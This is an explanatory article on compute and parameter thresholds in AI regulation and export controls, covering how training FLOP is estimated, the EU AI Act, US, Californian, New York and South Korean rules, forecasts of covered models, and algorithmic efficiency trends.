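# Compute and parameter thresholds in AI regulation and export control, and the effect of rivalry between states on safety caps

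## What is counted, and what the limits are for

Compute and parameter limits are numbers that governments use to decide which AI models to regulate, which AI training chips companies may sell abroad, or which models may be exported. The United States, the European Union and China have all adopted or drafted rules that use them. Some researchers and company leaders want a ceiling that no developer may exceed, because the largest models could become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them. Others object that a ceiling in one country would mainly help its rivals. The debate involves several quantities that are easy to confuse.

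### How analysts count the work of training

An AI model covered by these rules is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large model is trained on trillions of them.

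Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that training compute for large models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. Analysts use a rule of thumb:

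training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI systems, explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, so one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. To learn from the error, the computer then works backwards through the layers. In each layer it calculates how the error depends on the parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction back to the layer before. Each of those calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction did, so working backwards adds about 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of about 6.

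The rule leaves out some computation, including attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, counted compute in essentially this way and ignored attention because it usually came to less than 10% of the total. Ignoring it is less safe for models that handle a million tokens at once, where attention can account for most of the compute. Still, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the formula the standard approximation, and it works well for conventional models. For example, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25.

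That Llama model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are sparse. Much of their network consists of blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A sparse model therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which is the number of parameters it uses for any one token. The formula uses the active count because inactive parameters add no computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model whose two counts differ widely.

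| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × active parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (sparse) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The DeepSeek model has about four times as many total parameters as the Llama model but used about a quarter of the training compute. (Putting DeepSeek's total parameter count into the formula by mistake gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, some 33 times too much.) A rule in parameters and a rule in FLOP can therefore rank two models in opposite order, and the choice between them affects countries differently. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that developers who are short of chips favour sparse designs,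 so a count in FLOP makes Chinese models look weaker than they are. China's draft export rules of October 2026 include a test of 2 trillion total parameters alongside one in FLOP. A parameter threshold also has a weakness, since a designer can stay below it by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

Outsiders' figures for compute are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. In Epoch AI's database of models, documented in *Estimation*, even the highest confidence grade means a 90% chance that a figure is within a factor of three of the true value, in either direction. Sources also disagree about what to count. After the main run, or pre-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Heim and Koessler would leave this further training out because in 2024 it usually added around 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small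 robotics model. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes it, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

A few per cent more compute can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The table's figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP covers only DeepSeek's pre-training and is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and merged them into one. If that work used just 5% as much compute as pre-training, the model would exceed the threshold under the EU's counting method but not under Heim and Koessler's.

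### Total work and speed

FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two relate as kilometres do to kilometres per hour. They are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" as a plural of the amount. For example, the policy paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces compute thresholds as a measure of operations per second, but then lists 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs, which are totals.

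Total FLOP is speed in FLOP/s multiplied by time in seconds. Nvidia's A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so Heim and Koessler calculate that it could perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Meta used up to 16,384 of the faster H100 chips for its Llama model and got about 400 trillion FLOP/s out of each. At that rate, the cluster would need 67 days of uninterrupted work to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would take 134 days to produce an equally good model.

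Rules for chips and rules for models use different units. When Nvidia ships a chip, officials can't know how much work it will do over its life or for whom, but its top speed is on the data sheet, so export rules limit that. Rules for models count the total computation used in training, because it bears on what the finished model can do, whereas the speed of the cluster does not. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's errors.

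A limit on the speed of each chip does not by itself limit the total number of operations a buyer can perform. The buyer can reach the same total with more chips or a longer run, but a large run will take more money, electricity or time. Chips in a big cluster also work well below the peak speed on their data sheet, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta's ran at about 41% of their peak, and Epoch AI puts the usual range at 30 to 50%. Calculating a run's total operations therefore means multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the percentage of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. A foreign government may not know any of these four figures with confidence. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, set one reporting threshold for models in total operations and another for computing clusters in operations per second.

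### One number in three jobs

That order set the threshold for models at 10^26 FLOP, and other rules with different purposes have since used the same figure. The cluster that trained Llama would take about 177 days to reach it. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, estimates that a training run of this size would take about 35 million hours on H100 chips. At the 2024 price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $69 million, or about $104 million with an allowance for failed runs. Clark assumes that the developer uses a low-precision format that roughly doubles the chip's speed.

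Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

When 10^26 operations is a threshold for duties, as it was in the 2023 order and is in California's SB 53, a company may train and release a model above it but takes on obligations. Under the 2023 order, the company had to tell the government about the training run, hand over the results of safety tests and report how it protected the model from theft. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute thresholds and little more. They regard compute as a crude proxy for danger that can identify which models to examine more closely, and they want evaluations of the model itself to determine which precautions it needs. If the threshold is somewhat off, a company may have to do paperwork for a harmless model, or regulators may miss a risky one in the initial screening.

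Where 10^26 FLOP of training compute triggers an export licence, a company can still train the model and sell access to it at home without permission. It needs official approval only to send the parameters, or some other core part of the technology, abroad. The United States applied this threshold to exports of model parameters in a January 2025 rule that it later abandoned, and China's draft applies it to exports of Chinese models. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the draft, a model may need a licence once the rules take effect if it meets any one of three tests, which cover FLOP, parameters and world-leading capability. ChinaTalk, relying on estimates by Epoch AI, found no released Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP as of 20 October 2026 and put the largest at about 2 × 10^25, so the FLOP test would not yet apply to any of them.

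A licence rule controls who can obtain a model but does not change what the model can do. Officials may still defend it on safety grounds. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* quotes China's commerce ministry, whose stated aims included preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control".

Finally, if 10^26 FLOP is a cap, the company has to shrink the run by a sixth or drop it. None of the government rules described so far sets a cap, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals for international agreements with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, some of them alongside lower thresholds and limits on speed. Meta's 2024 model used nearly forty times the compute that the lowest of these caps would allow. The highest cap is ten times the threshold in California's law.

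A cap also needs much more enforcement than a threshold. A reporting duty can be useful if the main developers are honest about what they train, but a cap has to be enforced before a run ends, even against developers who don't want to disclose it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would have to control every collection of specialised AI chips large enough to break the limit, including undeclared ones. In practice, the limit on total computation then becomes a question of computing speed, because inspectors can find chips but not FLOP. The factor of three in outside estimates also becomes a serious problem, since a foreign run that analysts put at 10^26 FLOP could be a third of that or three times as much.

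### The dispute over caps

A cap can be one-sided, binding only the developers of one country or bloc, or shared, binding rival states. Most of the dispute is about one-sided caps.

Supporters of a cap argue that developers are building models faster than researchers can understand them. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so developers keep producing models of a size that nobody has studied, and they find out what a model can do only after they have made it. Even Heim and Koessler, who do not argue for a cap, see high uncertainty about how much risk a given amount of compute carries. A cap would keep training compute, the largest input, from growing while researchers worked out how to test and control existing models. Compute is suited to a cap because developers can estimate it before training begins and because very few suppliers make the hardware. TSMC makes almost all of the most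 advanced processors. In response to the worry about rivals, supporters argue that a system its own developer cannot control endangers every country, including the one that built it, so no country gains by building it first. They therefore consider even a few months' delay worthwhile.

Opponents reply that a cap restrains only the people who obey it. If one country stops at 10^26 FLOP and another does not, the world still gets the more powerful models a little later, from a government that was less willing to hold back. That government would then have better tools for cyberattacks and war, and the country that stopped would have less say over any later agreement. Its safety researchers would also no longer have the most capable models to study. The lead it gives up may be small to begin with. *DeepSeek-V4* places its own best model three to six months behind the frontier, based on reasoning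 tests against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the developer's own estimate, and it relies on one kind of test. But if it is roughly right, DeepSeek got that close with about a tenth of 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, and a rival might catch up without ever reaching the other side's cap.

The largest Chinese training runs, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to grow fivefold to reach a one-sided cap of 10^26. That would take about 14 months at the worldwide growth rate, and longer if Chinese developers stay short of chips. Supporters of the cap would spend those months on safety work, while opponents expect the capped country to lose its lead during them. A shared cap would remove much of the opponents' objection, provided that each government could tell whether the other was complying.

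## Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute

The European Union, South Korea and California already use training compute to decide which developers have to notify a regulator, test their models or publish a safety plan. These requirements are milder than a cap on compute. The EU has the most detailed rules on how to count training compute.

### How the EU's threshold works

The EU's AI Act has two thresholds for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only a guide, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. The provider of a general-purpose model above this threshold,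 meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, wherever the company has its headquarters.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and cyberattack.

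The provider counts the operations itself and must start before the main training run, because it has to reserve the chips by then anyway. It may calculate the total from its chip usage or from the model's design, as 6 × parameters × tokens. Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer that switches to a faster low-precision format reaches the threshold sooner.

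The Commission wants providers to count nearly all the compute that makes the model more capable, including later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. But 200 billion of those tokens are synthetic, the best tenth of 2 trillion that the company generated with an older 400-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this added 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the discarded text too, so the total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If only the kept text counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24.

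Providers can exclude compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, generating publicly available synthetic data, and training any "parent" model whose outputs they use for distillation. The last exemption could matter a great deal for a company that trains one very large model and distils it into smaller ones for sale, because the large model's training compute does not count towards the smaller models' totals. The exemption also makes it harder to tell whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute was 3% below the threshold, exceeds it. The compute DeepSeek used to train its specialist models counts if it merged their parameters into the final model, but not if it used them only as teachers.

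The Commission allows providers' estimates of training compute to be off by up to 30%, because exact figures are hard to get before a run has finished. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25.

If the estimate of training compute is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over the threshold.

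#### Contesting the presumption

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The provider must prove that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark results or forecasts from smaller models. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it considers that such a model still has risks that need managing. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

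This route should become easier for models near the threshold, because the legal test compares a model with "the most advanced models", a group that changes as new models are released. The Commission also takes into account how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 was close to the frontier in 2023, but a provider that releases one in 2026 has a much better case that it is not close to the frontier.

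The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

#### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Meta's Llama model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than most developers have used to train any model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach these levels. In practice, the rule leaves out nearly everyone who fine-tunes an open-weight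 model, including anyone who uses a small amount of compute to remove its safeguards.

#### Enforcement

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

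Providers of these models still have no official technical standards to follow. The Commission had not yet requested any, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that standards would.

### The 10^26 line in the United States and South Korea

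President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, call it the first compute threshold in force anywhere. No known model had reached that level at the time, so the threshold would first apply to the next generation of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, while four models had already passed the EU's 10^25 by the end of that year, so the EU's figure covered the leading models of the day.

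The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, where even a small model might help someone make a weapon. It also set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster that fast would take less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at peak speed, or about a month at the 40% utilisation that Meta achieved. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

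California's SB 1047 would have gone further. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would also have counted as a new model. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Jack Clark estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $69 million. At that price, a model could have exceeded the compute threshold and still cost too little to be covered.

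Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and argued against thresholds as such in his veto message. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict rules to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting.

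Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses small, specialised models, but that is a stronger reason to add provisions for them, as the federal order did for biology and the EU does with its power to designate, than to leave large models unregulated. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The main change was in the duties. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

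New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a test of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, then replaced the cost test with California's test of $500 million in revenue. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue test. Revenue tests spare young companies the heavier paperwork, but revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to what its model can do. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a model as large as any other and still escape the main duties.

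South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, gives the threshold as 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, citing the government's notice on the implementing decree. A draft notice summarised by Baker Botts, another law firm, combined this threshold with further risk-based criteria, so exceeding it may not be enough to bring a model under the rules. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that South Korea was the first country to enforce safety requirements for frontier models. The EU's duties already applied by then, but the Commission could not yet punish violations.

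| Rule | Threshold | Status in October 2026 | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, safety tests and security measures |
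| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Release reports, incident reports, published risk plan for large companies |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Published safety plan, incident reports |
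| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, possibly with other criteria | In force since January 2026 | Risk management and user protection over the model's life, reporting of results |

### Why legislators start with compute

Training compute can be estimated earlier than any other measure, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before there is a model for a regulator to test. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can in principle verify the figure, and they consider compute much better suited to a first screening than the other available measures.

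Pistillo and colleagues also argue that a compute threshold spares universities, small companies and individual researchers without the law having to define any of them, because a training run large enough to cross it costs many millions of dollars. They also consider size itself a reason for caution, because larger models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since gradual progress doesn't show up in the scores if nearly correct answers get no credit. Pistillo and colleagues reply that, for many tasks, only a fully correct answer is useful.

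Both papers treat the threshold as a trigger for closer examination and recommend that regulators update it. Lennart Heim is an author of each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The EU's law is fairly close to what they recommend. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must evaluate it, and the results influence which safeguards it needs. SB 53 is further from their recommendations because it relies on large companies to write their own plans and, unlike the EU's law, has no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless.

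### How many models will cross the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers use more compute for training. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models to forecast how many models such thresholds will cover.

They first estimated how fast the total compute used for AI would grow. The historical record suggested 6.3-fold growth a year, and another researcher's more detailed forecast suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

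Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of all training compute, and the next size down used most of the rest. They assumed that this pattern would hold. They also guessed that the largest single run would use between 5% and 50% of each year's total. This share has a big effect on the results, because if the largest run uses half of the total, at most one other developer can match it, but if it uses 5%, there is room for twenty runs of that size. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different values to produce the ranges below.

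| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the predicted range. This supports the method less than they suggest, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. The database also leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low. But the totals are worldwide, and the EU's law imposes no duties for a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe. The table is most useful as a forecast of how fast the group will grow, and is only a rough guide to the Commission's future cases.

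#### Calls to raise the EU's figure

The growing numbers have led some governments to ask for a higher threshold. France wanted the Commission to update it before the duties began to apply in August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, 2025). Germany joined France's call. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the two governments hoped to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

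The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

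Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The forecast has 81 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, close to the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. The change would also bring the EU into line with California and South Korea. But the threshold would no longer capture models that are powerful now. ChinaTalk put the largest released Chinese model at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of October 2026, so every Chinese model would fall below the new threshold, and the Commission would have to designate individually any it wanted to cover. Efficiency gains also weigh against raising the threshold, because they let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

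Researchers have suggested ways to avoid arguing over a single number. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, propose reviewing the threshold regularly. Another study in the same series, the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describes a test that combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one measure of general ability and compares the result with that of a reference model the regulator chooses. This measure is closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but it can't be applied until a model exists. It could help decide which models leave the category, but compute would still be needed for early warning.

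Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If the rules applied to any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, they would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But a model could drop out of the rules because a competitor had built a bigger one, without becoming any less dangerous. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run in the world, even if the company behind it doesn't report to the regulator.

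### What outsiders can check

The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the company's own service, do not publish exact training FLOP counts. There are no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 either. The usual formula for calculating FLOP requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, which the companies also keep secret.

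The secrecy matters little for the very largest models. If a company has used 10^27 FLOP, an outsider's estimate that is too low by a factor of three is still more than three times the highest threshold in the table of laws. Models near a threshold are harder to classify. With the same margin of error, an outsider can't tell whether a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is under the EU's threshold or well over it, and the same is true of a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and California's threshold. Companies also have the most to gain from careful accounting in this range, because leaving out one batch of synthetic data can keep a model under the threshold.

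The European Commission can demand the records behind a provider's compute figure, though it must keep business secrets confidential. A journalist or rival company that suspects a provider of failing to report a model has little evidence to check. California's law doesn't require developers to disclose their compute, so each company decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Open-weight models are easier to check, because anyone can count their parameters and developers such as Meta and DeepSeek publish the number of training tokens. Outsiders can therefore check the compute of the leading Chinese models, which are mostly open, more closely than that of the more advanced American models.

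## How well compute and parameters track dangerous capability

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone write malware or design a pathogen. Compute is a better guide than parameter count, and it identifies the most capable general-purpose models of a given year fairly well. It is much worse at marking a fixed level of danger over several years, because developers keep learning to reach the same capability with less computation.

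### Why capability rises with compute

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train it on more text, or both, and the model then gets better at predicting text. Predicting text well is not the same as being capable, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for a link in 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models. They assumed that each model has one level of capability and each of 38 benchmarks one level of difficulty, and that a model scores about 50% where the two are equal. Then they found the levels that best fitted the scores. The fitting used no information about compute, yet the capability levels rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

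capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same recipe within each generation. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points. On the same scale, the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ten times the compute, with no other improvement, would cover a little over a third of that gap.

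A single capability score leaves out differences that matter for safety. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their fitted general scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. Coding skill is directly relevant to cyberattacks, so two models with the same compute and the same general score may not be equally dangerous.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

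When b rises, developers can reach an old level of capability with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will then, after t years, take

10^26 / g^t

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), after three years it is 1/27 of the original, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At g = 6, it is 1/216 of the original, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The cluster that trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model would take 177 days to meet the original requirement, but could do the g = 3 run in about a week and the g = 6 run in about 20 hours.

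| Yearly fall (g) | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year (g = 10), matching today's 10^26 FLOP models would take only 10^23 FLOP in three years, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

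Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. They found that b, the part of a model's capability score not explained by training compute, rose by 0.297 points a year among frontier models, excluding distilled ones. The score rises by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, and e^(0.297/0.168) is 5.9. Capability would therefore keep rising by about 0.3 points a year if nobody increased training compute. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 points a year, so on these figures freezing compute would remove a little less than half of the progress.

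### Why the estimates of g disagree

For some time the usual figure was 3, from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 2 to 60. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress describe how fast followers catch up. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the minimum compute needed for a given benchmark score fell. The median across score levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Followers have an advantage over the leader because they can train on the outputs of the model they are catching up with and know that the goal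 is reachable.

The individual results are very noisy because each line runs through only a few models. One score level implied a twofold fall a year and another a 30,000-fold fall. In the discussion below *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of the analysis, a critic called the method unreliable and pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. But the same critic's forecast for the following year implied about a 13-fold fall, which is far more than threefold.

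Another cause of disagreement is that some inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten. The big gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Based on the study's curves, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts that gain at 6.3-fold for a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold for one of 3 × 10^16.

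According to Gundlach and colleagues, two changes of this kind, the other being a better balance between parameters and training text, accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from developers using a few old ones at ever larger scale, and efficiency has improved much more slowly for small models. However, they extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at about 10^18, which weakens the finding.

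The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), relies most on the cost of running open-weight models to reach a fixed score on a science benchmark, adjusted for cheaper hardware. That measure alone gives about 3.2 a year. Pooling it with three estimates based on training gives about 2.5.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
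| Gundlach and colleagues, converted by Epoch AI | 2.2 | None given | Pre-training at about 10^23 FLOP, mostly without gains from better data |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | Mainly compute for running a model |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Training compute at the frontier, without distilled models |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | Best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning |
| MIRI | 20 | 2–200 | Overall expectation for catching up, including distillation |

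Even a single method can give very different estimates of g. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 5 and 4 from the first two Llama generations but about 20 from the third, and could not explain the difference.

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know how long a threshold will keep covering a dangerous capability, since it doesn't matter to the regulator whether a follower reached that capability by invention or by distillation. A rate of three is probably too low for that purpose, but the data are too noisy to support any exact higher figure. Progress would probably be slower than the catch-up figures imply if everyone obeyed a cap, because followers would have no larger models to learn from and developers could not get more out of old inventions by scaling them up. Past data can't show how much slower, because compute and software improved together, as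 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and some gains attributed to software may have been possible only with larger runs.

### What training compute leaves out

#### Computing at the time of use

A model can often do better on a hard problem, with no increase in training compute, by writing out long intermediate reasoning or by making many attempts and picking the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 41 on the index behind MIRI's estimate when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first.

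The extra compute used for reasoning is small compared with training. A dense model with 405 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, leaving attention aside. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, and the model would have to do that almost 500 million times to match the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama. Heavy reasoning therefore takes a lot of compute when a company serves millions of people, but little when someone has only a few hard questions.

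A model below a training compute threshold might perform as well as one above it if it uses more compute when it runs, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer doesn't know when training starts.

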